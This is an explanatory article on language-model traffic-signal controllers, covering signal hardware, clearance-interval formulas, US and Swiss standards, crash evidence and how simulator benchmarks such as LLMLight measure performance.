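# Language models as traffic-signal controllers: what simulator tests can and cannot show about safety

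## How traffic signals are controlled and where a language model can fit

A traffic signal makes streams of traffic whose paths cross take turns, and a controller in a roadside cabinet sets the order and length of the turns. *sumoITScontrol* (Riehl, Kouvelas and Makridis, 2026) dates the first electric signal to Cleveland in 1914. Fixed timetables became standard by the middle of the century, and signals that respond to traffic developed from them. Since 2023, researchers have also tried using large language models for part of this work. These are the AI systems behind chatbots, and they take in and produce text. A language-model controller, in the broad sense, is any system in which such a model chooses, corrects or advises on signal settings. Nearly all such controllers have run only in simulation.

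### From detector to lamp

At an example junction, a main road running east–west meets a side street. The main road has a green light when a car pulls up on the side street.

When a car on the side street stops over a loop of wire in the pavement, it changes the loop's inductance. An amplifier in the cabinet registers the change and sends a detection to the local controller, which records a *call*, meaning that someone is waiting. The controller then determines when to end the main road's green. It first runs a yellow interval for the main road, whose proper length depends on speed and braking. It then runs an all-red interval, in which all conflicting movements face red so that the junction can clear, before giving the side street a green.

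In the US cabinets described in the U.S. Access Board's *Interfacing Accessible Pedestrian Signals (APS) with Traffic Signal Control Equipment*, the controller sends 12-volt commands to load switches, which put 120 volts on the terminals that feed the green, yellow and red lamps. A separate device, the conflict monitor, measures the voltage at those terminals. If two conflicting greens have power at once, or a signal shows no colour, the monitor overrides the controller and sets the whole junction flashing. Some monitors also detect a yellow that is too short. The monitor has no information about traffic, so it does not block a green that is lawful but badly chosen.

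Flashing is a reduced mode of operation that drivers can still understand. Under Caltrans' *California MUTCD 2026 Edition* (2026), the state's version of the national signal standard, every ordinary green goes dark during flashing, and two approaches may both flash yellow only if they do not conflict.

Many cities also run a central system that stores timing plans and sends them to the cabinets. *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Central Traffic Signal Systems*, a procurement guide from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), notes that most local controllers use timing parameters received over a standard interface. Software that adjusts those parameters to live traffic can run inside the central system, on its own server, or on a processor in the cabinet. A language model would most naturally go in one of these places. The local controller, the load switches and the conflict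 monitor would then stand between its output and the lamps.

### How a controller decides

A signal controller chooses between phases. A phase is a set of compatible movements that receive green together, such as through traffic from the east and the west. Traffic engineers also include the yellow and the red clearance in the phase, as FHWA does. Research on learned control tends to leave them out. *ProcessLight* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines a phase as a group of non-conflicting movements that the controller picks from a list. The definition determines whether the controller is responsible for the yellow or other software adds it afterwards.

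Each green must last at least a set time, called the minimum green, so that drivers have time to react to it. FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* (an archived edition, since replaced) warns that too short a minimum risks rear-end crashes. It gives typical values of 10 to 15 seconds for through traffic on a major road with a speed limit above 40 mph, and 2 to 5 seconds for a left turn.

Fixed-time control repeats a preset sequence of greens, yellows and reds, often with different plans for different hours and days. It needs no detectors, so detector failures cannot disrupt it, and its predictable timing allows coordination with neighbouring signals. However, it cannot respond to an unexpected surge in traffic. According to *Chat2SPaT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), it remains the most common method in practice because of its cost and reliability.

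Actuated control uses detector readings and fixed rules to decide when to extend or end a green. After the minimum green, each arriving vehicle extends the phase a little. If no vehicle arrives within a set time, the phase "gaps out" and the signal moves to the next phase. If traffic keeps arriving, the phase ends at a maximum green, which also prevents a main-road detector stuck in the "on" position from holding the side street at red indefinitely. A semi-actuated junction has detectors only on the minor movements and stays green on the main road until one of them registers demand.

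Adaptive control changes the plan itself as traffic changes. SCOOT and SCATS are the established adaptive systems, and Riehl and colleagues built a simplified controller in their style. At the end of each cycle, it measures how close the busiest lane is to capacity. It adjusts the plan in small, gradual steps, lengthening or shortening the cycle for a whole group of junctions, moving green time towards the most saturated approach at each one, and shifting the start times along the road so that platoons of cars meet successive greens.

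Max pressure is much simpler. It gives green to the phase with the largest difference between upstream and downstream queues, a rule that came from a method for routing data packets through wireless networks. Suppose 12 cars wait east–west and 9 already stand in the roads they would enter, while 7 wait north–south with 1 car ahead of them. The pressures are 12 − 9 = 3 and 7 − 1 = 6, so north–south goes first despite its shorter queue, because the east–west cars have little room to move into. The version that Riehl and colleagues supply counts only the incoming queues, so it would pick east–west here. Researchers often compare new controllers with max pressure, so it helps to know which version they ran.

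Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error against a numerical reward, usually shorter queues. The trained controller is a neural network that turns a row of numbers into a phase. Zhao and colleagues list two known weaknesses: it is hard to see why the network chose a phase, and its performance can become unstable when traffic differs from what it trained on. Researchers hope that language models will improve on both, since they can write out reasons and apply general knowledge to new situations.

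Traffic simulators allow trial and error without real-world consequences. A microscopic simulator moves each vehicle separately, using a driver model, in time steps of a second or less. At every step, the model adjusts each car's speed to the gap ahead and determines whether it changes lane. SUMO, a widely used open-source simulator, lets an outside program read the simulated detectors and set the simulated lights during a run. Departure times and driver behaviour vary randomly, so the same controller scores differently from run to run. Riehl and colleagues complain that many published studies report only a single run, and that a small reported gain may be no more than this random variation.

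### What a language model receives and returns

The simulator (or, on a street, the detectors) produces numbers, and a language model works on text. A program therefore writes the numbers into a prompt. In ProcessLight the prompt holds queue lengths and vehicle counts for the junction and its neighbours, recent trends, a description of the task, the list of permitted phases, and a guide to the steps of reasoning that the model should go through: local demand, congestion downstream, fairness between phases and so on. Zhao and colleagues write the whole exchange as

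(Y, a) = π(Prompt(O, D, G, A)),

where π is the model, O the traffic observation, D the task description, G the reasoning guide and A the set of phases. The model returns Y, its written reasoning, and a, one phase from the set.

Other systems differ in what the model is told and what it decides. *OracleTSC* (2026) gives the model the number of vehicles in each lane, the two previous traffic states and the actions taken in them. *DGLight* (2026) divides each approach into segments by distance from the junction and counts the vehicles in each, so that the model can distinguish queued vehicles from approaching ones. In *A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts* (2025), the model chooses which phase gets the green and how long it lasts, starting from a reference time that depends on the longer of the two queues the phase serves.

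The menu contains only groups of non-conflicting movements, so a model that picks from it cannot give two crossing movements a green light at the same time. But the model's answer is generated text, and other software has to extract a phase from it. The text may contain no phase, or one that is not on the menu. Zhao and colleagues include a training reward for producing every required step in the prescribed format, which suggests that models do not always do so.

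### Four degrees of authority

One survey, *Exploring the Roles of Large Language Models in Reshaping Transportation Systems* (Nie, Sun and Ma, 2025), groups these systems by function: processing information, encoding knowledge, generating components, or helping with decisions. For safety, it is more useful to ask how far a model's answer can get before something else can stop it. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Sabir, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates a system's authority from its capability.

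| Authority | When the model runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the next phase | At each decision | "North–south through traffic goes next." |
| Corrects another controller | At each decision, after a first proposal | An RL controller proposes east–west; the model changes it to north–south. |
| Advises on parameters or plans | When conditions change | "A crash has blocked part of this lane; assume it carries half the usual flow." |
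| Writes plans or code offline | Before the signal uses them | An engineer describes a weekday plan and the model drafts it. |

In ProcessLight, OracleTSC, DGLight and the early, much-cited *LLMLight* (2023), the language model controls the signal directly. Each of its answers applies to one green phase, and then it makes a new decision.

*ReasonLight* (2026) uses a language model to correct an RL controller. The controller proposes a phase, and the language model compares the proposal with traffic data and a description of what cameras show, then keeps or revises it. Software checks that the junction currently allows the revised phase. If every attempt fails, the controller's original choice runs, so a missing answer does little damage. A poor revision can still take effect if it names an available phase, because the software checks only availability.

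Wei, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Virtual Traffic Police*, argue for giving the model a less direct role. When there is an incident, such as a crash or roadworks, their system tells the model the incident's time, place and type. The model returns new values for parameters that engineers normally fix in advance, such as the rate at which a lane can discharge vehicles. A conventional adaptive controller still chooses the timings. They oppose direct control because cities would have to replace a lot of equipment, the models respond too slowly for phase changes that need a response within a second, and a model that invents facts might give green to a blocked approach.

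The argument about speed seems too strong. An actuated controller must react at once when a gap appears, but choosing the next phase is less urgent. A minimum green of several seconds gives a slow model time to answer, though its decision will be based on slightly outdated queue data. The worry about invented facts is more serious, but it also applies when the model works at the upper level. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong answer can produce a wrong parameter, and they add a verification step for that reason.

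A language model can write control code offline, so that the model itself plays no part in running the live signal. *SignalClaw* (2026) argues for this approach because a model call takes roughly one to three seconds and may give different answers to the same question, which makes a controller hard to certify. Instead, the model writes short scoring programs, a simulator tests them, the better ones go back to the model for improvement, and only the finished code runs at the junction. That code executes in microseconds, and an engineer can read it. *EvolveSignal* (2025) applies the same idea to fixed-time plans, and *EvoSignal* (2026) applies it to programs that combine several control strategies. These systems are language-model controllers only in a loose sense, because the model finishes its work before the code is put into use.

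Chat2SPaT, a tool from Wang and colleagues, drafts timing plans instead of code. An engineer types a description such as "NBT and SBT 31 s" (northbound and southbound through traffic, 31 seconds), and the model turns it into a structured record of the phases, their order and any special treatment. Ordinary scripts then do the arithmetic, treating each phase's share of the cycle as the sum of its green, yellow, all-red and a few smaller items. If the smaller items are zero, a 31-second share with a 3-second yellow and a 2-second all-red leaves 26 seconds of green. The scripts then check that conflicting movements never run together and that pedestrians get at least 7 seconds of walk signal, and they warn the engineer if a plan fails.

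Wang and colleagues tested this on 306 descriptions in English and Chinese, 26 of them deliberately invalid. A plan counted as correct only if every light had the right colour in every second of the cycle. GPT-4o, the best of the four models, scored 91.83% overall, so it got about one plan in twelve wrong. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones would very likely do better.

The kinds of error are more informative than the rate. Models sometimes paired the pedestrian crossing on the northern side with northbound through traffic, presumably because both involve the word "north", but northbound cars leave the junction over that crossing. The researchers now have the model write "default" instead of choosing the pairing, and a script fills in the right movement. Checks of this sort cannot catch a lawful plan that differs from what the engineer wanted. The two checks that Wang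 and colleagues describe also would not detect a one-second yellow, although the tool lets users set yellow and all-red times through the chat.

Moving the model further from direct control of the signals does not reduce every risk, because a wrong plan repeats every cycle until somebody notices, while a wrong phase choice lasts for only one green. Working offline does give a person or a test time to find the mistake before the plan is used. Sabir and colleagues reviewed 42 groups of studies across transport and recommend leaving low-level control, hard constraints and the safety fallback to specialist systems that others can verify, or to accountable people.

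### Safety, reliability, efficiency and security

Papers in this field often conflate safety, reliability, efficiency and security, which are distinct. A signal is safe if it does no harm, reliable if it does the required thing every time, efficient if road users lose little time, and secure if it resists tampering.

Suppose a language model picks the phase every ten seconds where the main road meets the side street. Over a day it cuts average delay by a tenth compared with the old fixed-time plan, so it is efficient. But if one answer in 200 contains no usable phase, it is also unreliable. At 360 decisions an hour, that makes nearly two failures an hour, or about 43 a day, and they don't show up in the daily average.

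The safety of a failed answer depends on how the rest of the equipment responds. If the local controller holds the current green until the next answer, drivers on the side street wait another ten seconds and probably nobody is hurt. If several answers fail in a row, the wait grows, and some pedestrians will give up and cross on red. If the software around the model responds to an empty answer by switching to another phase without a yellow, a single failure could cause a crash. By contrast, the old fixed-time plan was slow but did the same thing every time.

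Efficiency and safety can also conflict in a single setting, the minimum green time. FHWA's timing manual cites simulations by Lin in which delay was lowest with minimum greens under 4 seconds. But the manual suggests 7 seconds or more for through traffic on major roads, because drivers expect it. If a controller could set its own minimum green and were rewarded only for reducing delay, the reward would favor greens shorter than drivers expect.

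Security differs from the other three because a controller can work correctly and still be insecure. If someone feeds false counts into the detectors, the controller makes sound decisions about traffic that does not exist. Language models add a new way to feed in false information because they accept written text. Wei and colleagues suggest that where a junction has no camera, drivers and passengers could report incidents through a mapping app. A false report of a crash in one lane would then change the signal's parameters without any component malfunctioning.

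## What a safe change from green to red requires

If a traffic light's yellow is too short, some approaching drivers are too close to the junction to stop comfortably and too far away to get through before cross traffic starts. Engineers call the stretch of road where this happens the dilemma zone. A long enough yellow, followed by an all-red interval where the junction needs one, removes this zone.

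### The yellow and all-red formulas

Take a car travelling at speed v when the yellow appears. Its driver needs a perception-reaction time t before braking, and in that time the car covers a distance vt. Braking at a constant rate a takes a further v²/(2a). The driver can therefore stop comfortably from any distance of at least

vt + v²/(2a).

A driver who carries on at the same speed covers vY during a yellow of Y seconds, so anyone nearer than vY reaches the stop line in time. Every driver has a safe option if vY is at least as long as the stopping distance. Setting the two equal and dividing by v gives the shortest sufficient yellow on level ground:

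Y = t + v/(2a).

On a slope, 2a becomes 2a + 64.4g (in feet and seconds), where g is the gradient as a fraction and is negative downhill, so a downhill approach needs a longer yellow.

A car that crosses the stop line at the last instant of yellow still has the whole junction ahead of it. If W is the distance from the stop line to the far edge of the farthest conflicting lane, and L is the length of the car, the all-red interval that lets it clear is

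R = (W + L)/v.

The usual US values are t = 1 second and a = 10 ft/s². The driver studies behind them were more than 25 years old when McGee, Moriarty and colleagues checked these values on the road for *Guidelines for Timing Yellow and Red Intervals at Signalized Intersections* (2011). They observed about 7,500 vehicles in 320 hours of video from more than 80 approaches in five states, and confirmed both values. For v, they recommend the 85th-percentile speed, which 85% of drivers do not exceed. Where nobody has measured it, the speed limit plus 7 mph is a close estimate.

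At 45 mph, or 66 ft/s, the yellow lasts 1 + 66/20 = 4.3 seconds. If W is 80 feet and the car is 20 feet long, the all-red lasts 100/66 = 1.5 seconds. A 73.5-foot truck would need 2.3 seconds, but the standard calculation uses the car's length.

If that yellow lasts only 3 seconds, a driver still needs 284 feet to stop but covers only 198 feet before the red, which leaves a dilemma zone 86 feet long. A driver 240 feet from the line when the yellow begins must either brake at 12.5 ft/s² or cross 0.6 seconds after the red begins. Many drivers can brake that hard. McGee and colleagues cite an experiment in which average rates ranged from 12.3 ft/s² for the oldest drivers to 14.4 ft/s² for the youngest. But the formula has to suit people who brake more gently than average, as well as the drivers behind them.

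Solving the formula for speed shows that a 3-second yellow is enough up to v = 2a(Y − t) = 40 ft/s, or about 27 mph. Allowing for the usual 7 mph of speeding, this corresponds to a 20 mph limit. A worked table in Baltimore Metropolitan Council's *Yellow Change Interval for Through Movement*, which rounds speeds up, gives 3.6 seconds for a level road with a 25 mph limit and 5.1 seconds for one with a 45 mph limit. A constant 3-second yellow in a benchmark, such as LLMLight's (which adds 2 seconds of all-red), is therefore a convention that is adequate only for some roads.

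Britain uses a standard amber of 3 seconds (Salter, 1996, *Signal aspects and the intergreen period*). But British drivers are under a stricter rule. They must stop at amber unless, in the wording of *Light signals controlling traffic*, "to pull up might cause an accident". At 45 mph, a 3-second amber leaves no dilemma zone only if drivers will brake at up to 16.5 ft/s². Some will cross on red instead, and the rest of the intergreen has to protect them.

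A simulator can easily match the length of the yellow to the road's speed limit. *Traffic Lights with Auction-Based Controllers* (Baluja, Covell and Sukthankar, 2017) lets its controllers switch between phases in any order, so it uses a table with a separate yellow for each pair of greens. Each length is based on the highest speed limit among the lanes about to turn red. However, the published rule is v/a plus one second, which omits the factor of two in the standard formula's denominator. The rule therefore gives the time a car takes to come to a complete stop. At 45 mph that is 7.7 seconds, while the standard formula gives a little over 4.

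Even a correctly timed yellow leaves some drivers unsure whether to stop. McGee and colleagues describe a second kind of dilemma zone, between the points where 10% and 90% of drivers stop. Most studies place it between 2.5 and 5.5 seconds of travel from the stop line. This zone exists however long the yellow is, because drivers judge the same situation differently. If one driver stops and the driver behind expects to go through, a rear-end crash can follow. A controller that changes phase more often exposes more drivers to that decision, even if it times each change perfectly.

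### Five rules for every change

The formulas set lengths, but a controller also needs rules about which signals may follow which. Gao and Liu (2026), in *A Systematic Security Analysis of Traffic Signal Controllers*, group such rules into mutual exclusion, transition timing, and progress. Splitting the timing rules by what they protect gives five:

| Rule | What it demands |
|---|---|
| No conflicting greens | Two movements whose paths cross never have green together. |
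| Ordered intergreen | After the green for movement i ends, the green for a conflicting movement j waits at least D_ij seconds. |
| Minimum green | A green, once started, lasts at least its set minimum. |
| Pedestrian clearance | Conflicting traffic waits until someone who has just stepped off the kerb can finish crossing. |
| Eventual service | Every request for a green receives one. |

A list of permitted phases, like the one ProcessLight gives its model, enforces only the rule against conflicting greens. An observer can check that rule from the colours showing at a single instant. Checking the timing rules requires a record of when each signal changed, and checking eventual service requires a history of requests as well. Without a deadline, no finite test can show a breach of eventual service, because a driver who has waited an hour might still get a green in the next minute. An engineer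 therefore has to choose a maximum wait before a test can detect a breach.

### Why the order of movements matters

The required intergreen depends on which movement leaves and which one enters. Suppose a main road runs east–west, traffic keeps to the right, and every car travels at 44 ft/s (30 mph), which calls for a 3.2-second yellow. Eastbound cars meet the path of southbound cars 22 feet past the eastbound stop line. Southbound cars cross the westbound lanes first and reach the same point 90 feet past their stop line. Pedestrians walk 18 metres (59 feet) to cross the main road just beyond the eastbound stop line.

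The intergreen time is the yellow time, plus the time the last departing car needs to clear the point where the two paths cross, minus the time the first entering car needs to reach that point. The calculation assumes that the entering car arrives at full speed just as its light turns green.

If the eastbound green ends, the last car clears the point (22 + 20)/44 = 0.95 seconds after the yellow ends. The first southbound car needs 90/44 = 2.05 seconds to reach it, so the yellow alone is enough. In the opposite order, the last southbound car needs (90 + 20)/44 = 2.5 seconds to clear the point and the first eastbound car arrives after 0.5 seconds, so that change needs 2 seconds of all-red, for an intergreen of 5.2 seconds.

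The difference is much greater for pedestrians. At a walking speed of 1.2 m/s, someone who steps off the curb at the end of the walk signal needs 15 seconds to cross. A departing car needs less than a second after the yellow to clear the crossing, if the crossing's far edge is 15 feet past the stop line.

| Green ends for ↓ / starts for → | Eastbound | Southbound | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
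| Eastbound | – | 3.2 s | 4.0 s |
| Southbound | 5.2 s | – | no conflict |
| Pedestrians | 15.0 s | no conflict | – |

A constant intergreen of 5 seconds would be longer than necessary for a change from eastbound to southbound, slightly too short for the reverse, and 10 seconds too short for pedestrians. Software that reads a table of intergreen times with the rows and columns swapped would start eastbound traffic 2 seconds early. Gao and Liu found this kind of indexing error in a controller that the City of Helsinki helped to develop.

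### What the standards require

The national standard in the United States is the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD). FHWA (2023) adopted its 11th edition, which took effect in January 2024, and states publish their own versions. Wisconsin DOT's version, *Highway Traffic Signals*, requires a steady yellow after every green, except where a green arrow directly replaces a circular green. The yellow's duration must come from "engineering practices", and the manual recommends 3 to 6 seconds without prescribing a formula. It also recommends an all-red interval where engineering practice indicates one, normally of no more than 6 seconds.

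The manual has stricter rules for changing these values during operation. Within one timing plan, the yellow must not vary from cycle to cycle. The controller may lengthen an all-red if it detects a car that is about to run the red, but it may not shorten or skip an all-red except in one special left-turn sequence. It may not shorten a yellow even when an approaching fire engine or train takes over the signal. A language model that adjusted the yellow to the traffic at every change would therefore break the US standard, even if every yellow was long enough.

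Pedestrian times have weaker protection. The controller is allowed to shorten or omit the walk signal and the clearance time after it when an emergency vehicle or train takes over the signal, but not when it is only giving a bus priority.

Many agencies time the yellow and all-red intervals with a formula from the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE). ITE proposed the formula as a recommended practice in 1985 but never formally adopted that proposal, according to McGee and colleagues. Of the 267 North American agencies that answered their 2009 survey, 60% had no formal policy for timing these intervals. The shortest yellow that agencies allowed ranged from 1.5 to 4 seconds, with 3 seconds by far the most common.

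State law also affects the calculation. In most states a driver may enter at any time during the yellow, so the time to clear the junction belongs in the all-red. McGee and colleagues counted four states (Louisiana, Rhode Island, Tennessee and West Virginia) where a driver may enter on yellow only if the car can clear the junction before red. Under such a law, engineers typically include the clearing time in the yellow. In nine other states a driver may enter on yellow only if stopping is impossible or unsafe.

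The Swiss canton of Basel-Landschaft prescribes much more in *Mindest- Übergangs- und Zwischenzeitberechnung* (2024), instructions from its civil engineering office (Tiefbauamt) that bind everyone who plans or builds the canton's signals. Planners calculate an intergreen for each combination of clearing and entering traffic, with separate methods for cars, pedestrians, buses and trams. They assume that pedestrians clear at 1.2 m/s and that cars clear at 13.88 m/s where the limit is 50 km/h, or at 10 m/s or less in curves. Trams have two values, one for when a message confirms that the tram has left the junction and one for when that message fails to arrive.

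The American and Swiss methods make different assumptions about the entering car. McGee and colleagues found that a driver waiting at the line takes about 1.1 seconds to start and about 4.1 seconds to reach the nearest conflict point, so they allow engineers to subtract one second from the calculated all-red. The canton of Basel-Landschaft assumes that the entering car is already moving. Where the limit is 60 km/h or more, it tells planners to use an entry speed of at least 70 km/h, since experience shows that many drivers exceed the limit. It also recommends that two independent organisations calculate every intergreen and resolve any differences.

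### The dispute over turning vehicles

The basic formula assumes that a driver who does not stop carries on at a constant speed. A driver turning left has to slow down for the bend and so takes longer to reach the stop line. In 2020 ITE recommended an extended formula, which Baltimore Metropolitan Council's *Summary of Guidelines for Determining TS Change Clearance Intervals by ITE* sets out. On level ground it is

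Y = t + (v − v_E)/a + v_E/(2a),

where v_E is the speed at which the car enters the junction. The driver starts from the same critical stopping distance as before, reacts for t seconds, brakes from v to v_E, and covers the remaining distance at v_E. If the car does not slow down, v_E equals v and the formula becomes the old one.

The choice of formula makes a large difference to the length of the yellow. For left-turning cars on a road with a 40 mph limit, McGee and colleagues would assume an approach speed of 35 mph and use the basic formula, which gives 3.6 seconds. The extended formula gives 4.7 seconds for the same approach speed and an entry speed of 20 mph. In a study of 21 Texas junctions, summarised by McGee and colleagues, Yu and colleagues recommended only 3 seconds where approach speeds were 50 mph or lower. They found that existing left-turn yellows were too long and all-reds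 too short, though the total of the two was about right.

Vehicle data have not settled which formula to use for turns. In *Determining Yellow Change and Clearance Intervals for Left-Turning Phases*, Jerome, Liu and colleagues (2022) used recorded paths of connected vehicles in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Left-turning drivers slowed down, as the extended formula assumes, but usually earlier and more gently. ITE's webinar material, *An Update on Traffic Signal Change and Clearance Intervals* (2023), refers to "divergent and strongly held positions" and a strong need for primary data. ITE plans to reconvene a committee once a federal study is complete, according to its *Traffic Signal Change and Clearance Intervals*. Anyone who claims that a simulator test follows the ITE standard should therefore state which formula the test uses for turns.

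### What longer intervals do to violations and crashes

The best evidence on crashes comes from a trial that randomly assigned 122 junctions to an experimental or a control group (Retting and Chapline, 2002, *Changes in Crash Risk Following Re-Timing of Traffic Signal Change Intervals*). Of the 51 eligible experimental junctions, 40 needed new yellow or all-red times to match the 1985 ITE proposal. Over the next three years, the experimental junctions had 8% fewer reportable crashes than the controls (P = 0.08), 12% fewer injury crashes (P = 0.03) and 37% fewer crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists (P = 0.03).

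Randomisation makes it unlikely that the experimental junctions were improving anyway. But the trial changed the yellow and the all-red together, so it cannot separate their effects. It also could not show which types of crash the new timings prevented. *Modify change plus clearance interval to ITE 1985 Proposed Recommended Practice*, an entry in the CMF Clearinghouse database of crash-effect estimates, reports a 4% reduction in angle crashes from this study, with a standard error of 21 percentage points. The database also lists an 8% increase in rear-end injury crashes, with an equally large standard error. The trial was too small to measure the effect on angle crashes, the type that clearance times should prevent most directly.

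Longer yellows have a clearer effect on red-light running. In *Reducing red light running through longer yellow signal timing*, Retting, Ferguson and Farmer (2008) added about one second of yellow on six approaches to two junctions in Philadelphia and compared them with three unchanged junctions in a neighbouring state. Violations fell by 36%. Red-light cameras, which the city added some months later, cut the remaining violations by 96%. *Effect of yellow interval timing on red light violation frequency*, a before-and-after study, found that adding 0.5 to 1.5 seconds of yellow at least halved violations, as long as the yellow did not exceed 5.5 seconds. Drivers adapted to the longer yellow, but not enough to cancel the benefit.

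These percentages overstate the gain in safety. A longer yellow mostly legalizes crossings that would have been a fraction of a second late, and cross traffic starting from rest would rarely have reached those cars. A longer yellow may also add risk. McGee and colleagues found some studies in which rear-end crashes increased, and they cite one that called excessively long yellows "definitely" hazardous. They judged the evidence on adding an all-red interval to be unclear, because the strongest study found a modest short-term reduction in crashes but no lasting one.

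### Legal changes, unsafe service

A controller can obey every rule on yellow, all-red and conflicting greens and still run a junction badly. Suppose it always gives the next green to the longest queue. If one car is waiting on the side street and the main road never has fewer than five, the controller picks the main road every time, and the side street stays red all afternoon without a single improper signal change. Gao and Liu's 17 findings include a controller fault that blocks a phase in this way while demand persists. The remedy is a maximum wait that overrides the controller's choice. The MUTCD's rules on yellow and all-red contain no such limit because they govern how a green ends, not how soon the next one must come.

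Eastbound cars can also enter on a lawful green and then stop in the middle of the junction because the queue from the next signal fills the exit. The yellow and all-red still run for their full length, but the all-red formula assumes that the last car keeps moving at speed v, so the side street gets its green while the stopped cars block its path. Traffic law leaves this problem to drivers. A British green means go only "if the way is clear", and the US manual requires drivers with a green to yield to vehicles lawfully within the junction. A controller can prevent the blockage only if it has a measurement of the space downstream, which a count of incoming queues does not provide.

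Pedestrian clearance time depends on an assumed walking speed, and some people walk more slowly. On the 18-metre crossing in the example above, 15 seconds is exactly enough at 1.2 m/s. Someone who steps off at the last moment of the walk signal and walks at 0.8 m/s has covered 12 metres when the eastbound light turns green and needs another 7.5 seconds to reach the kerb.

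## How language-model controllers are tested in simulators

In most published tests, the language model chooses the next signal phase, other software handles the yellow and all-red intervals, and researchers measure how quickly cars get through a simulated road network. Most later studies follow the procedure that *LLMLight* established in 2023, and many reuse its junctions, traffic data and metrics.

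### One decision, step by step

Every junction in the LLMLight tests has four arms and four phases: east–west through traffic, east–west left turns, north–south through traffic, and north–south left turns. Right-turning cars may go at any time.

At each decision, a program reads the position and speed of every car on the lanes leading into the junction. It counts a car below a set speed as queued and a faster one as approaching. It also splits each lane into three segments by distance, and then writes the counts out as text. The example prompt in LLMLight contains these totals, along with a breakdown by direction and segment:

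| Phase | Queued cars | Approaching cars |
|---|---|---|
| East–west through | 5 | 5 |
| East–west left turns | 0 | 1 |
| North–south through | 2 | 7 |
| North–south left turns | 7 | 3 |

The model receives a prompt describing the junction and must choose the phase that would most improve traffic during the next green. Its instructions are to think step by step, pay most attention to long queues, treat distant cars as not urgent, and put its choice between two tags at the end. Given these counts, LLMLight's fine-tuned model compares the totals and picks the north–south left turns, because their queue of seven is the longest.

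A script reads the phase name from between the tags and passes it to the simulator. The simulator runs 30 seconds of green, 3 seconds of yellow and 2 seconds of all-red, and then the model makes its next decision from new counts. The model does not control these times. A slow answer does not affect the simulated traffic, because the simulated clock pauses until the answer arrives. At 35 seconds per decision, each junction makes about 103 decisions an hour.

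A one-line rule that always serves the longest queue would have made the same choice here, and the prompt's instructions come close to that rule. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *VLALight*, found the same overlap while preparing training data for a controller that works from roadside video. Their teacher, a much larger language model, mostly picked the longest queue when it was at least five vehicles longer than the second-longest, so for those cases they trained on the rule's answer and dropped the teacher's reasoning. A language model can therefore add most when the queues are of similar length, or when something other than queue length matters.

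### CityFlow, SUMO and the traffic data

LLMLight runs in CityFlow, an open-source simulator for reinforcement learning. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *CityFlow*, explain that a simulator is needed because a city produces only 1,440 training examples a day if each minute of real traffic counts as one. On a 30-by-30 grid of junctions with tens of thousands of vehicles, CityFlow ran 72 steps a second on eight processor threads, while SUMO, the older simulator, ran about three.

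CityFlow moves each car at the highest speed that satisfies several limits, including the speed limit, the car's acceleration, the signal ahead and a rule against collisions. The collision rule assumes that the car in front, travelling at v_L, might brake at its maximum rate d_L. The car behind changes its speed from v_F to s during one time step Δ, and must then be able to stop at its own maximum rate d_F:

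(v_F + s)Δ/2 + s²/(2d_F) ≤ gap + v_L²/(2d_L).

CityFlow calculates the highest speed at which each car can avoid a collision. Cars also stop at red, stop at yellow if they can, and give way to through traffic when turning across it. Because the cars never collide, a badly chosen signal phase can affect the scores only by causing delay.

Zhang and colleagues checked CityFlow against another simulator, SUMO, not against real traffic. At 100 to 500 vehicles an hour, average trip times in the two simulators differed by about 1% or less. But trips took about 41 seconds at the lowest volume and 46 at the highest, so the roads were never really congested. The check therefore provides little evidence about CityFlow's accuracy in heavy traffic, where the choice of phase matters most.

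SUMO is slower, but researchers can use it for less regular junctions. *A Graph-Based Control Interface for Traffic Signals on Heterogeneous Road Networks* (Braun, 2026) used SUMO's data on conflicting movements to automatically build lists of available signal phases for junctions in five German cities, which had between 2 and 12 phases each. SUMO's realism depends on its settings. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) kept the default driver settings because its junction was hypothetical and there were no real drivers to calibrate them against.

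The usual traffic data cover parts of three cities. The Jinan network has 12 junctions in an area of 400 by 800 metres. Its three traffic files, from different periods, each contain between 4,365 and 6,295 vehicles. The Hangzhou network has 16 junctions and two files, with 2,983 and 6,984 vehicles. The New York network covers 196 junctions on Manhattan's Upper East Side. Its two files, with 11,058 and 16,337 vehicles, come from taxi trips, which are only part of the traffic on those streets. A standard run replays one file for a simulated hour.

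### The three scores

Average travel time is the headline score. For N vehicles it is

T = (1/N) Σ (t_end − t_start),

the mean time between entering and leaving the network. Some cars are still on the road when the hour ends, and a study needs a rule for them. *CoordLight* (2026), a reinforcement-learning study in CityFlow, sets their end time to 3,600 seconds. Under that rule, a car that enters at minute 50 and gets stuck counts as a ten-minute trip, however much longer it would have taken. This flatters a controller that lets queues build up late in the run.

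Average queue length is the mean number of queued cars in the whole network. Average waiting time is the mean time a car spends queuing. LLMLight measures it per junction, but some other studies measure it over the whole trip, so waiting times from different papers may not be comparable.

### What LLMLight found

The best-known numbers are now history. LLMLight used the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and ChatGPT-3.5, which current models have long since overtaken. These are the results for Jinan 1, the busiest of the three Jinan files:

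| Controller | Travel time (s) | Queue (cars) | Waiting time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random switching | 597.62 | 687.35 | 99.46 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 536.79 | 952.93 | 155.62 |
| Fixed time | 481.79 | 491.03 | 70.99 |
| Max pressure | 281.58 | 170.71 | 44.53 |
| GPT-4 | 275.26 | 160.93 | 46.61 |
| Advanced-CoLight (RL) | 274.67 | 160.85 | 49.30 |
| Best fine-tuned model | 274.03 | 159.39 | 43.24 |

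The best fine-tuned model cut travel time by 208 seconds per trip, or 43%, compared with fixed time. Max pressure, which needs only a subtraction for each phase, cut it by 200 seconds. The fine-tuned model's travel time was 7.5 seconds, or 2.7%, shorter than max pressure's, and GPT-4's was 2.2% shorter. On the other four Jinan and Hangzhou files, the fine-tuned model's travel times were 2.1% to 4.9% shorter than max pressure's. Max pressure had shorter waiting times than the fine-tuned model on Jinan 2 and Jinan 3.

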